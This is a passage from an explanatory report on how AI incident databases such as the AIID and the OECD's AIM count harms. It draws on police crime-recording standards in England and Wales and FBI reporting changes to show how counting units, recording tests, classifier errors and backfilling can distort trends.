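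Police have written rules for part of this problem, including a "Finished Incident Rule", a "Principal Crime Rule" and the rule on counting victims (Home Office, 2003). AIID editors use their judgement, which may work well for each entry but still change over the years. If reporters lose interest in individual deepfakes and start writing about waves of them, the editors will create fewer incidents per harmful event and the count will understate growth.

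Counting news reports instead of incidents gives yet another result. At the time of the editors' study, the AIID had more than 3,000 reports for about 750 incidents, so a chart of reports would have been about four times as high as a chart of incidents. It would also have risen in any year when the press covered each incident more heavily.

### AIM's four-day window

In AIM, one record represents something closer to a burst of news coverage. The software adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears, to capture the peak of media interest. The OECD says articles published later are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". AIM's check for similar entries should catch some of these, but it compares summaries, and a summary of a lawsuit may not look much like a summary of the death that led to it.

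News coverage of an incident often lasts far longer than four days. Mengesha and colleagues note that articles may come out months or even years later, as the first reports give way to analysis and trend pieces, and they think the four-day window probably has a real effect on AIM's counts. For example, if a teenager died in February after long conversations with a chatbot, the family sued in October, and the company settled the following January, AIM could have three entries for one death, two in the first year and one in the second. This would be like police recording another murder when the killer went on trial and another when the killer appealed.

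If AIM split every event into the same number of entries each year, its totals would be too high but its growth rates would be right. But the stock of old events keeps growing, and any of them can return to the news. In an invented example, 100 new incidents happen every year. Each leads to one entry straight away, and one in five also leads to a stray entry in each of the next five years. A monitor that starts from nothing adds 100 entries in its first year, 120 in its second and 140 in its third. By the sixth year it adds 200, twice as many as in the first, although the number of new incidents per year has not changed.

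Nobody has measured how often this happens across all of AIM. AI harms seem prone to it because many lead to lawsuits, and each new case gives reporters a reason to retell the earlier ones.

### How the unit changes the growth rate

The study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice of unit. Their searches of the two databases support at least six growth rates for the same harm over the same two years:

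| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Harm count for those AIM cases | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Harm count for all matching AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000-fold to 55,000-fold |

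In AIM, the gap between entries and cases comes from duplicates and composite stories (articles about a general pattern). There were 8 matching entries for every individual case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025. Entries grew 9.6-fold because cases grew 3-fold and entries per case grew 3.2-fold. Using the number of entries to measure harm would have overstated the growth in known cases by a factor of about three.

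The AIID has fewer duplicates, but its entries are of different kinds. Of the 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give harmful answers, and three were composite stories. Both matches for 2024 were suicides.

Some AIID entries describe one instance of harm and others describe hundreds, so Mengesha and colleagues reasonably had a language model estimate a range for each entry. The very large figures in the last row are the sums of those ranges. Two of the composite stories account for nearly all of the 2025 total. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as self-harm.

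So the 5,000-fold growth compares different units, two deaths in 2024 and a company's estimate of how many users were in distress in 2025. Many users were presumably in distress in 2024 too, but the AIID had no matching entry that put a number on them. The jump mostly shows when somebody published a figure. A police force's burglary count would also jump if it recorded two burglaries one year and entered a survey's estimate of all burglaries in the country the next.

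Counting individual cases gives 3-fold growth in both databases. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, because both databases rely mainly on the news and probably include some of the same cases. The counts are also small, with four cases in AIM and eight in the AIID. If cases were equally likely to fall in either year, there would be a 31% chance of at least three of AIM's four falling in the second year, and a 14% chance of at least six of the AIID's eight doing so. Mengesha and colleagues say only that the database figures point in the same direction as their separate estimate of harmful conversations, which grew 1.7-fold, and the data can't support much more than that.

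None of these units is right for every purpose. A count of events gives the Dutch benefits scandal the same weight as a single wrongful arrest. A count of victims reflects the difference in scale, but one entry with a loose estimate can dominate the total, as it did here. For a trend in AI harm, individual cases are probably the safest of the six choices because a reader can check each one. However, they miss harm that never leads to a story about a particular person.

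Counting incidents takes a lot of work. To study one kind of harm in one country, Mengesha and colleagues had to download the AIM data in pieces, because the site limits each download to 100 results, and then remove duplicates and composite stories.

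## Changes in the test for making a record

Suppose a man phones the police and says someone punched him outside a pub. He has no bruise and can't name a witness. One officer believes him and records an assault. Another looks for a witness, finds none, and records nothing. Both work under the same law and counting rules, but the first officer's force will report more crime.

The recording standard sets how much evidence a report needs before it becomes a record. A looser standard raises p, the inclusion probability, and may also let in more false records. Police in England and Wales adopted a looser standard in April 2002. In November 2024, the OECD changed the test that AIM applies. The police case is easier to follow because the Home Office estimated how many records the change added.

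### The National Crime Recording Standard

In the years before the change, inspectors examined eight police forces and found recording rates between 55% and 82%, according to the Home Office's *The National Crime Recording Standard (NCRS)*. With differences that large, a force could have a high crime rate just because its officers recorded more of what people told them. Chief police officers drew up the National Crime Recording Standard in response. A few forces started using it early, and all were using it by 1 April 2002.

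Under the standard, police must record a crime against an identified victim if, on the balance of probability, the circumstances as reported amount to a crime in law and there is "no credible evidence to the contrary". For many forces, this meant recording a crime when in doubt, where previously they would not have. Simmons and Dodd (2003) explain in *Crime in England and Wales* that officers had previously satisfied themselves that a crime had taken place, while the new test relied more on the victim's account. The police now record a crime against the man outside the pub unless they find a good reason to disbelieve him.

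The test is stricter for other kinds of report. If a passer-by reports a fight and no victim comes forward, police don't have to record a crime. To record drug possession or another offence without an individual victim, they need evidence for each element of the offence.

Many officers resented the loss of discretion, and some forces never fully accepted it. HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), a police inspectorate report, describes a conference of chief officers twelve years after the change. Speakers there cited two children under ten, one caught stealing from a shop, whom police had taken home to their parents without recording a crime. The speakers thought a record would have criminalised the children. The rules required police to record both offences, because a crime record is an administrative entry and a child under ten cannot be prosecuted.

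### How the Home Office measured the effect

Comparing crime totals before and after April 2002 would have mixed the effect of the standard with any real change in crime. The Home Office used the forces' incident logs to separate the two. Police log calls about possible crimes even if they later decide that no crime took place, so the logs roughly measure how many possible crimes the public brought to the police. Each force reported its numbers of crime-related incidents and recorded crimes, and statisticians compared the ratio of crimes to incidents before and after the change, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2003). If a force recorded 600 crimes per 1,000 incidents under the old practice and 660 under the new one, the estimated effect of the standard would be a 10% increase in recorded crime.

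That was the national result for 2002/03, at the bottom of the range that chief officers had expected. According to IFSEC Insider's *Police to unveil true crime figures*, they had predicted a rise of 10% to 15% based on trials in five forces, and recorded crime in the West Midlands trial rose 16%.

The effect varied between forces. A minister gave an estimate of 9% for Humberside in Hansard (2004). Hansard also records an estimate of 12% for the Metropolitan Police in London, in a year when the force's recorded total rose only 2%. This implies that crime there fell by about 9% on a like-for-like basis.

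It varied even more between offences, as the estimates from Simmons and Dodd show:

| Offence group | Effect of the standard | Change from 2001/02, unadjusted | Change from 2001/02, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded crime | 10% | +7% | −3% |
| Violence against the person | 23% | +28% | +5% |
| Theft | 9% | +4% | −4% |
| Criminal damage | 9% | +4% | −4% |
| Domestic burglary | 3% | +2% | −2% |
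| Robbery | 3% | −11% | −14% |

The standard made the most difference where officers had used the most discretion. Police already recorded 94% of reported burglaries in which something was stolen, so a looser test could add few more. The officer's opinion had mattered a great deal in minor assaults, where the evidence is often one person's word against another's.

The method could not produce separate estimates for sexual offences, fraud or drug offences, so the Home Office calculated the effect on total crime directly instead of adding up the groups. It also assumes that officers kept logging incidents as before. If the new standard led them to log calls they had previously ignored, the number of incidents would rise along with the number of crimes, and the ratio would understate the effect.

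The victimisation survey gives a partial check on the 10% estimate. Its interviewers ask victims whether they told the police, so statisticians can estimate what share of reported crimes the police recorded. For offences covered by both the survey and police records, Simmons and Dodd put that share at 62% in the year to September 2001 and 70% a year later, a 13% increase in records per reported crime. A slightly longer list of offences gives a 9% increase. The 10% estimate lies between the two, although the standard was in national use for only six months of the second year.

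### Two breaks in five years

The 14% effect of the 1998 counting rules and the 10% effect of the standard would together have produced about 25% more records of the same crimes in 2002/03 than in 1997/98 (1.14 × 1.10 = 1.254).

The published total rose by about 30% over those years, from 4.5 million to just under 5.9 million, and nearly all of the rise came from two changes in method. Dividing 1.30 by 1.254, the combined effect of those changes, leaves an increase of 3% to 4%. This agrees with the official finding, reported by a minister in Hansard, that like-for-like recorded crime was "broadly unchanged".

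The victimisation survey shows crime falling by 25% between 1997 and 2002/03. Some of the difference between the survey and the adjusted police figures arises because the police total includes offences outside the survey, such as shoplifting and drug possession. But police had also been recording a growing share of reported crimes since 1995, well before they adopted the new standard, and some forces were slow to apply the 1998 rules. A bridging factor measured when the rules change misses gradual shifts before and after. The adjusted police figures are much better than the raw ones, but they probably still understate the fall.

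### The same standard, applied differently

In July 2003 the government announced that it would not adjust the figures for the effect of the standard again, because that effect appeared complete for the crimes the standard mainly targeted (Hansard, 2003). Simmons and Dodd had warned that month that the effect on violence might still be growing.

Police recording practice became more inclusive, then less so. According to *The shifting sands of recorded crime*, an article from the Police Foundation, a British policing think tank, police recorded between 50% and 60% of survey-reported crimes in the 1980s and 1990s. That share peaked at just over 90% in 2003/04, then fell gradually to around 70% in 2012/13.

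The peak may be partly an artefact of two changes. The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) notes that the list of offences that statisticians compare changed slightly between 1999 and 2003, and a revised version of the standard took effect in April 2003, according to the Home Office's *Counting Rules*. The long decline afterwards is harder to dismiss as an artefact, since police were supposed to be applying the same basic test throughout. If the share of reported crimes that police record falls from 90% to 70%, recorded crime falls by 22% even though victims report just as many crimes. The Police Foundation attributes the decline in this share to forces paying less attention to data quality as the new standard aged, in years when the government judged them by their crime figures.

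The share then jumped to just above 80% in 2013/14, when MPs, statisticians and inspectors were all examining crime recording. In London, a senior officer said that within two years the police had gone from recording 40% of violent incidents reported by phone to recording 75%. That change alone would produce almost 90% more records from the same calls. The *Evening Standard* reported that violent crime in London had soared by 22%.

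### The 2014 inspection

HMIC measured under-recording directly in a 2014 inspection of all 43 police forces in England and Wales. Its auditors sampled the forces' incident logs and crime reports from the year to October 2013. They found 6,880 reported crimes in the sample and checked whether police had recorded each one as the rules required. The sample was large enough for a national estimate but too small to rank the forces.

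Police had failed to record 19% of the crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The rate was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Officers had also wrongly cancelled 664 of the 3,246 cancelled records that the auditors reviewed, including more than 200 records of rape. The rules let officers cancel a record if they obtain verifiable information that no crime took place, but not if they only doubt that one did.

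These rates may be too low. HMIC looked mainly in places where it expected to find crimes, and it could not audit the routes by which about 8% of recorded crime reached the police, such as a conversation with an officer on patrol. The survey includes reports that never reached a log, which may help explain why the survey comparison for 2012/13 suggested that police recorded only about 70% of reported crime, while the inspection found 81%.

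HMIC blamed under-recording on poor supervision and officers' ignorance of the rules. It found little hard evidence of deliberate manipulation, although several forces accepted that pressure to meet targets had distorted recording in the past. A committee of MPs called the evidence for such distortion incontrovertible. The disagreement matters for police discipline, but failing to record a crime lowers the count by the same amount whether or not it was deliberate.

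### The figures since 2014

In January 2014 the UK's statistics authority withdrew the official accreditation of police recorded crime statistics because the underlying records might not be reliable. The figures still lacked accreditation in July 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) bulletin *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). The exception is the separate index of homicides, which regained its accreditation in December 2016, according to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026).

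Recording has since improved a great deal. The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, estimates in *How effectively do the police record crime?* (August 2025) that police recorded 94.8% of reported crime in 2023–25, including 93.6% of violence. It compares these figures with 80.5% and 66.9% in 2014. But the Home Office changed its counting rules in 2023, so that police no longer had to record certain second offences by the same person. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* warns that results before and after the change are not comparable. The last figure under the earlier rules, from inspections in 2021 and 2022, was 92.4%, so the rule change does not explain most of the improvement.

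Recorded crime, excluding fraud and computer misuse, rose 44%, from 3.6 million crimes in the year to March 2015 to 5.2 million in the year to March 2026. ONS attributes the increase largely to better recording, but the improvement in the inspection figures from 80.5% to 94.8% would raise the count by only about 18%, less than half of the increase. Other causes, such as new offences and victims being more willing to report crimes, presumably account for much of the rest, since the survey shows that most kinds of crime against households and individuals fell over the decade.

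Changes in recording still affect the yearly figures. In the year to March 2026, police recorded 9% fewer robberies of individuals. But total recorded robberies rose 10%, mainly because forces had improved how they record robberies of businesses.

### Whether the standard was worth it

Some critics thought from the start that the standard's burdens outweighed its benefits. In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, Hallam (2003) argued that it had significantly increased bureaucracy and auditing, and might have only a modest effect on the reliability of the figures. The Home Office replied to such complaints that the standard sets no targets and that officers need only provide enough information to justify how they classify a crime.

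Later evidence partly supports Hallam. By 2013, eleven years after the standard came into force, police were still failing to record a third of reported violence. But recording improved after regular outside audits resumed in 2014, and all nine forces that the Office for Statistics Regulation interviewed said the inspections had been instrumental. So the auditing that Hallam counted as a cost seems to have caused much of the improvement. Forces can also get worse between audits. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of reported crime in 2016 but 85.6% in the 2021–22 inspections.

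### How AIM decides what to record

AIM's software makes the decision that a police officer makes about a phone call, but it makes it about news stories. The OECD describes five steps, which run every day on events from the previous one to four days:

1. AIM retrieves events that carry an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", from Event Registry.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, filters out events whose summaries seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the remaining events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
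3. The same two models classify each article about the event, using its text instead of the summary. The event takes the most common label among its articles. If none of them describes an incident or hazard, AIM drops the event.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles, which AIM selects by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.
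5. o3-mini decides whether to merge the new event with any of the ten most similar existing entries.

Steps 2 and 3 contain the recording standard. Like the police test of 2002, it takes the account largely at face value, and the OECD does not independently verify what the articles report. But police can question a victim further or visit the scene, while AIM has only the articles.

Checking every article should remove many mistakes, but it could also favour heavily reported events. It is unclear whether articles labelled "unrelated" count in the vote. If they don't, a single misread article could keep an irrelevant event in the database. If each article had a 2% chance of being misread and errors were independent, an irrelevant event with one article would have a 2% chance of being kept, while one with 20 articles would have a 33% chance. Such events would still have to pass step 2 first,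 and errors on similar articles are unlikely to be independent, so the real gap is probably smaller.

### One percentage point of false positives

AIM analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and accepts around 10, according to the OECD's summary of the method. The same page gives an average of 30 a day, which is closer to how fast AIM grew in the second half of 2026. On either figure, nearly all candidates are irrelevant, so wrongly accepting even a small share of them would greatly inflate the count.

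The number of events that AIM accepts in a day, before it merges duplicates, is

A = sT + f(N − T)

where

- N is the number of candidate events;
- T is the number of those that are genuine incidents or hazards;
- s is the share of genuine events that the classifier accepts;
- f is the share of irrelevant events that it accepts by mistake, called the false positive rate.

When 10 of 1,000 daily events are genuine (T = 10, N = 1,000), a perfect classifier accepts only those 10. If the false positive rate f rises from zero to 1%, the classifier also accepts about 10 of the 990 irrelevant events, and the daily count rises from 10 to about 20. It still labels 99% of all events correctly, but about half of the events it adds to the database are irrelevant. With 30 genuine events a day, the same false positive rate raises the count by about a third, from 30 to about 40.

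Missing genuine events has a much smaller effect. If T is 10 and s falls from 100% to 99%, the database loses one event every ten days.

False positives can also create a trend when the classifier stays the same. Suppose f is 1%, T stays at 10, and the number of candidates doubles to 2,000 because journalists write more about AI. AIM then accepts about 30 events a day instead of 20, so its count grows by half even though there are no more incidents than before.

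Police have less of this problem because a much larger share of the reports they consider describe real crimes. HMICFRS found that about 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, including some that officers had recorded as a precaution.

### The break in November 2024

The OECD's methodology page gives no error rates for the old classifier or the new one, so outside readers cannot tell from it whether the change raised or lowered AIM's count. Language models are probably better at the task than the earlier machine-learning classifier, but even a better classifier causes a break in the series. Suppose 1,000 candidates a day include 10 genuine events. If the false positive rate fell from 2% to 1%, the daily count would drop from about 30 to about 20, which a reader might mistake for a sudden improvement in AI safety.

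According to the OECD's methodology page on 2 December 2026, two years after the switch, older incidents and hazards were still being re-annotated. The page did not give both the old and new counts for the same period, so AIM's users cannot calculate how much of any change across November 2024 came from the classifier. By contrast, the Home Office published adjusted and unadjusted crime figures about 15 months after the new police standard took effect nationally.

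The OECD presents its five steps as the method in use since November 2024, but OpenAI did not release o3-mini, the model that writes summaries and merges events, until January 2025. The OECD must therefore have changed the model for those tasks at least once since the switch. This could affect u, the number of records per event, because a model that merges more readily produces fewer records from the same news. The OECD will probably also have to replace GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini eventually, since both date from 2024. Each replacement could shift f by a fraction of a percentage point, which would be enough to matter.

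### The MIT tracker's classifier

The MIT AI Incident Tracker only re-sorts incidents from the AIID, so its language model's mistakes can change how many incidents appear under each type of risk or level of severity, but not the total. Some readers will care more about a rise in severe incidents than in the total.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that Mylius built as a proof of concept. The tool called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, identified the harms and assigned the type and cause of risk. In the second, it rated severity in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. Mylius gave the model only a structured list of harms for the second call, because commentary in the original news reports had led to wrong ratings.

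In spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. A few ratings differed by much more, sometimes because the reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Disagreement was more common for harms that require judgement than for harms measured in numbers, such as deaths or money lost. Mylius planned a fuller study and advised treating any trends as illustrative until it was done. These figures date from April 2025, and later versions of the tool may do better.

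Errors of this size can badly distort a small category. Suppose that 100 of 1,600 incidents deserve the highest severity rating, and the tool wrongly gives that rating to 3% of the other 1,500. That adds 45 incidents, making the category look 45% larger, unless the tool also wrongly gives a similar number of the most severe incidents a lower rating. If the error rate stays constant, the category's size is wrong but its growth may still be roughly right. A change of model could alter the error rate, and in April 2025 the tool was using whichever version of Claude Sonnet was the latest. If the tracker classified new incidents with a new version and kept the old ratings, its severity charts would have a break at every upgrade. Classifying every incident with the same version avoids this, and takes only a few thousand calls for fewer than 2,000 incidents.

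## Changes in who reports and who searches

A count can also change because different people send in reports or search for them, even when the definition, the counting unit and the recording standard stay the same. This changes p, the inclusion probability. The United States had an unusually large example in 2021, when the national crime data stopped covering about a third of the population.

### The FBI's missing agencies

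For decades, American police agencies could report to the FBI in two formats. The older Summary Reporting System collected totals for each type of crime, while the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) collects a detailed record of each incident. On 1 January 2021 the FBI stopped accepting the older format. Reporting is voluntary, and many of the roughly 18,000 agencies had not converted their record systems in time.

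The older system typically covered 98% of the population, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Completeness*. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Variance Estimation* puts coverage in 2021 at 65.7%. The Marshall Project's *The Problem With the FBI's Missing Crime Data* (2022) reported that about 7,000 agencies were missing, and CNN (2022) noted that the New York and Los Angeles police had sent no data. If the crime rate had been the same across the country and had not changed, the total number of reported crimes would still have fallen by a third.

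The switch also changed a counting rule, though this was a smaller problem than the missing agencies. Under the older system, an agency reported only the most serious offence in an incident, while NIBRS accepts up to ten. Hanson (2021), in *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*, reviewed studies of this change, and none had found a significant effect on reported crime rates.

To produce national totals anyway, the FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated what the missing agencies would have reported. A technical report from the Office of Justice Programs describes the method, which has three main parts:

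- Statisticians give extra weight to agencies that did report, so that these can stand in for the ones that did not. In an invented example, a group of similar towns has a million residents, and the forces covering half of them report 2,000 burglaries. The estimate for the whole group is 4,000.
- They fill in details that are missing from the records they do have, such as a victim's age.
- They calculate a confidence interval for each estimate, to show how uncertain it is.

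The estimates for 2020 also came from NIBRS data, so they could be compared with those for 2021. According to the FBI's *2021 Crime in the Nation Summary* (2022), violent crime fell 1.0%, from 1,326,600 offences to 1,313,200, and murders rose 4.3%, to 22,900. Neither change was statistically significant, nor was an 8.9% fall in the robbery rate. The FBI therefore could not say with confidence whether murder had risen, although its best estimate was an increase of about 900 deaths.

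Weighting works if the missing agencies resemble the ones used to represent them. That is doubtful for New York, since no other American city is close to its size. As a partial check, the Bureau of Justice Statistics reported that the victimisation survey also showed no significant change in the violent crime rate in 2021. A large error in the national trend is therefore unlikely, but neither measure was precise enough to detect a small change.

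The FBI's hate crime figures include no such estimates and count only what agencies send in. The first 2021 figures, released in December 2022, showed a slight fall from 2020. But they came from places with 215 million residents, down from 306 million for the 2020 figures, according to ASIS International's *FBI Hate Crimes Report Plagued by Lack of Data*. Chicago was among the places that reported for 2021, but it reported no hate crimes.

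The FBI then accepted further reports, including some in the old format, from 3,025 agencies covering another 87 million people. The FBI (2023) announced three months later that, with these reports added, hate crimes had risen 11.6%, from 8,120 to 9,065. The combined coverage of about 302 million people was close to the 2020 figure, so this comparison is much fairer than the first, which showed a slight fall because of the missing agencies.

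Coverage has since recovered, partly because the FBI went back to accepting both formats. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts coverage at 96.2% of the population. That is nearly 50% higher than in 2021, so anyone who simply added up each year's reports would find a large increase in crime that did not happen.

The FBI might have avoided much of this by relying on a sample of agencies. Around 2012 the Bureau of Justice Statistics began a project to collect detailed data from such a sample, and it and the FBI concluded that 400 carefully selected agencies would be enough to measure national trends accurately. The FBI later decided to move every agency to the new system instead, as the Council on Criminal Justice recounts. Data from a few hundred agencies that report every year can show a trend more accurately than data from 12,000 agencies if the set that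 reports changes from year to year.

All these repairs require a list of everyone who could report. The FBI can look up which agencies exist, how many people each one covers, and which ones have sent nothing. Nobody has a similar list of the people who might report an AI harm. If a newspaper in Lagos drops its technology reporter, fewer Nigerian incidents will reach the databases, but the data won't show a gap, and statisticians can't compensate by giving extra weight to the remaining newspapers.

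### A few people supply most of the reports

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Atherton made 3,336 of the named submissions, and the other 122 named contributors averaged about 13 each, though their contributions were also uneven. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* and found that most submitters had sent a single report, while the most prolific were current or former editors.

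With so few regular contributors, one person's habits can affect the count. If Atherton took six months off, submissions might fall by more than half. The number of new incidents would probably fall by less, because the AIID has about four submissions for every incident and other people would presumably still submit the most famous cases.

Richards and colleagues also spoke informally with a prolific submitter, who said they stopped searching for more reports on an incident when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports per incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, therefore depends partly on how much free time submitters had. Richards and colleagues decided not to treat it as a key factor in their analysis. The submitter was talking about finding more articles on a known incident, but the time available must also limit how many new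 incidents a volunteer can find.

Contributors' interests can also affect which incidents are recorded. The AIID had seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues warn that this focus on policing may reflect the choices of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. ShotSpotter may well deserve the attention, but seven entries don't show that it causes more harm than a system with one entry.

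Limited data collection seems to have lowered the AIID's figures in at least one year, 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, gave this, rather than a fall in incidents, as the reason the database took in fewer reports that year. They were business students writing on the AIID's own blog, and they did not explain how they knew. If they are right, growth rates measured from 2022 start from an artificially low base.

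Contributors are also changing how they search. According to Mengesha and colleagues, some use keyword alerts, and some use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages. As these tools improve, the same volunteer can search more of the world's press in the same time, and the inclusion probability will rise most for countries that the AIID used to miss.

A single source can also dominate official figures. American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but it doesn't require them to search for it. The number of these reports marked as involving generative AI jumped in 2025, largely because of one company's reports.

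That label can cover an image that an AI model produced, a real photograph that a user uploaded to get a sexualised version, or old photographs that a company found in its training data. All are serious, but in the last case nobody has used AI to abuse a child, and the number of such reports can soar when one company starts scanning its data. Without a breakdown by company and type of material, the jump is not good evidence of how fast AI-generated abuse is growing.

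### Searching for old incidents

Between February and April 2026, the AIID added 109 incident numbers. Atherton explained that these included many older events because he had been running concentrated searches of news and fact-checking services in the Balkans and the rest of southeastern Europe for incidents the AIID had missed. By the dates in his list, 45 of the 109 events happened during those three months, 17 in January, 33 in 2025, and 14 between 2017 and 2024.

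Twelve of the records concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. They include a fake video from December 2023 in which the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić seemed to endorse an investment scheme. These records affect the breakdown by type of harm as well as the total. Scams using synthetic media were the largest category in Atherton's list, with 22 records, followed by political misinformation with 16. Without the twelve records, each category would have 13.

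Adding records for earlier events is called backfilling. It is good for the database, which becomes more complete, but it makes trends harder to read. In the previous quarter, from November 2025 to January 2026, the AIID added 108 incident numbers, which Atherton also listed with their dates. Sorting both lists by date gives three different trends:

| How the records are counted | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | Feb – Apr 2026 | Change |
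|---|---|---|---|
| By date of entry | 108 | 109 | +1% |
| By date of event, as known at the end of each quarter | 62 | 45 | −27% |
| By date of event, as known at the end of April 2026 | 90 | 45 | −50% |

The first row shows how much the editors added, regardless of when the events took place. The last row shows what someone would have seen if they had downloaded the database at the end of April and plotted incidents by date. AI incidents appear to halve in that row because the earlier quarter had had three more months to collect late records. The count for January 2026 alone rose from 13 incidents at the end of that month to 30 by the end of April.

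The middle row is the fairest of the three because it gives both quarters the same amount of time. Even that 27% fall may not be real. If Atherton spent more of the second quarter on Croatian and Bulgarian stories from 2024, he had less time for incidents from March.

Some event dates are also doubtful. Deepfake images circulated during Ireland's 2024 general election campaign, but the AIID lists the incident under a date in February 2025, which is the wrong year. A date like this may come from a news article or a lawsuit, so a series by event date is still partly a series by publication date.

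Adding 50 newly found incidents from 2023 to a database makes growth over several years look faster if incidents are counted by the date they were entered, and slower if they are counted by the date they happened.

### Whether editors or events set the pace

The AIID's two quarterly totals differ by only one, although the number of events from within the quarter fell from 62 to 45. This would fit editors who can process about 36 incidents a month and fill any spare time with older ones. But it is weak evidence by itself, because two successive totals would be within one of each other about 8% of the time if new records arrived at random at a steady rate of about 108 a quarter. The next quarter's total was 148, so any limit on how many incidents the editors can process isn't fixed.

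There seem to be many more unrecorded incidents than the AIID adds. When Atherton searched the press of a few small countries closely, he found incidents that the database had missed for years, and he has not yet searched many other countries this way. As long as so many incidents remain unrecorded, the number of records added each quarter probably depends more on the hours people spend searching and editing than on how many harmful events took place. A burst of widely reported incidents could still raise the number, because those need little searching.

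Three kinds of data would help to settle the question:

- **The queue.** If submissions wait longer and longer while the number of new incidents stays flat, the editors are the bottleneck. If the queue is usually almost empty, the limit is how much people submit. The AIID has a public page for its submission queue, so an outsider who saved a copy every week could measure this.
- **How each incident was found.** Incidents that contributors came across in their ordinary reading should be counted separately from those that turned up in a deliberate search. A rise only in the second group would point to more searching.
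- **Hours and sources searched.** Suppose an editor spends 40 hours on the Bulgarian press of 2024 and finds 8 incidents, then spends 40 hours on the same newspapers for 2025 and finds 16. That would be decent evidence that published incidents in Bulgaria had doubled. If the second search took 80 hours, it would show very little.

Even perfect records of this kind would only separate changes in the editors' effort from changes in the amount of news available. They could not show whether journalists had become more interested in AI.

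### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD has tried to allow for journalists' interest by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. The summary of *AI incidents analysis and trends*, an OECD presentation about its monitor AIM, reports that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI-related events remained stable. By October 2026 the OECD said on AIM's front page that incidents had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". AIM changed its classifier in November 2024, which may have contributed to either result.

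A stable or falling share sounds reassuring, but its meaning depends on an assumption about the press. Suppose AIM finds 1,000 AI-related events a day one year and 2,000 the next, while the incidents among them rise from 10 to 15. The count has grown by half and the share has fallen from 1% to 0.75%. Two readings are possible:

- If journalists cover twice as much of everything to do with AI, including its harms, each harmful event is twice as likely to reach the news as before. Fifteen incidents then represent 25% less harm than 10 did the year before.
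- If the extra stories are all about product launches and share prices, each harmful event is as likely to reach the news as before. Harm has then risen by 50%.

The share of AI news is R/N, where N is the number of AI-related events in the news. If u is constant, the share follows total harm (E × h) only if p grows in proportion to N, and the count follows it only if p does not change. Neither assumption is likely to hold for every kind of harm. A fatal robotaxi crash was already almost certain to make the news, so its p cannot double. But a chatbot's bad medical advice may be several times more likely to become a story than it was in 2022. The true trend in harm could lie between the trends in the two measures, or outside that range if, for example, reporters lose interest in a harm once it becomes routine.

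AIM's false positives could also keep the share stable. They tend to grow in proportion to the volume of AI news, so the more of them there are, the flatter the share will look, whatever happens to real incidents.

More talk about AI can also produce records directly. On 22 October 2026, AIM listed as hazards a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, a warning from IMF and OECD officials about inequality, and a prediction of a flood of short-lived crypto games. These may be worth recording, but if twice as many economists publish forecasts next year, the combined count of incidents and hazards will rise even if the economy and the AI systems stay the same.

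Shares within the incident data have a similar weakness. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and describes each theme's coverage relative to the others as increasing, intermittent or declining. Since the shares must add up to 100%, a theme can decline even if the number of stories about it doesn't fall. If privacy has 20 of 100 stories one year and 20 of 200 the next, because there are 100 more stories about deepfakes, its share drops from 20% to 10%.

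AIM's sources are also due to change. The OECD says it is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These sources should add harms that newspapers ignore, but they will also raise the count from the day they start. To keep counts comparable over time, the OECD would need to label each record with its source so that users can still count incidents from the news separately.

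## What the published AI incident trends support

The most widely quoted AI incident trend comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that AIID incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. It also reports that AIM's monthly incident count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. It says both databases "show a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

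The published figures show that reports of AI incidents have increased sharply, but they are much weaker evidence of whether harm has increased as sharply.

### Four editions and two databases

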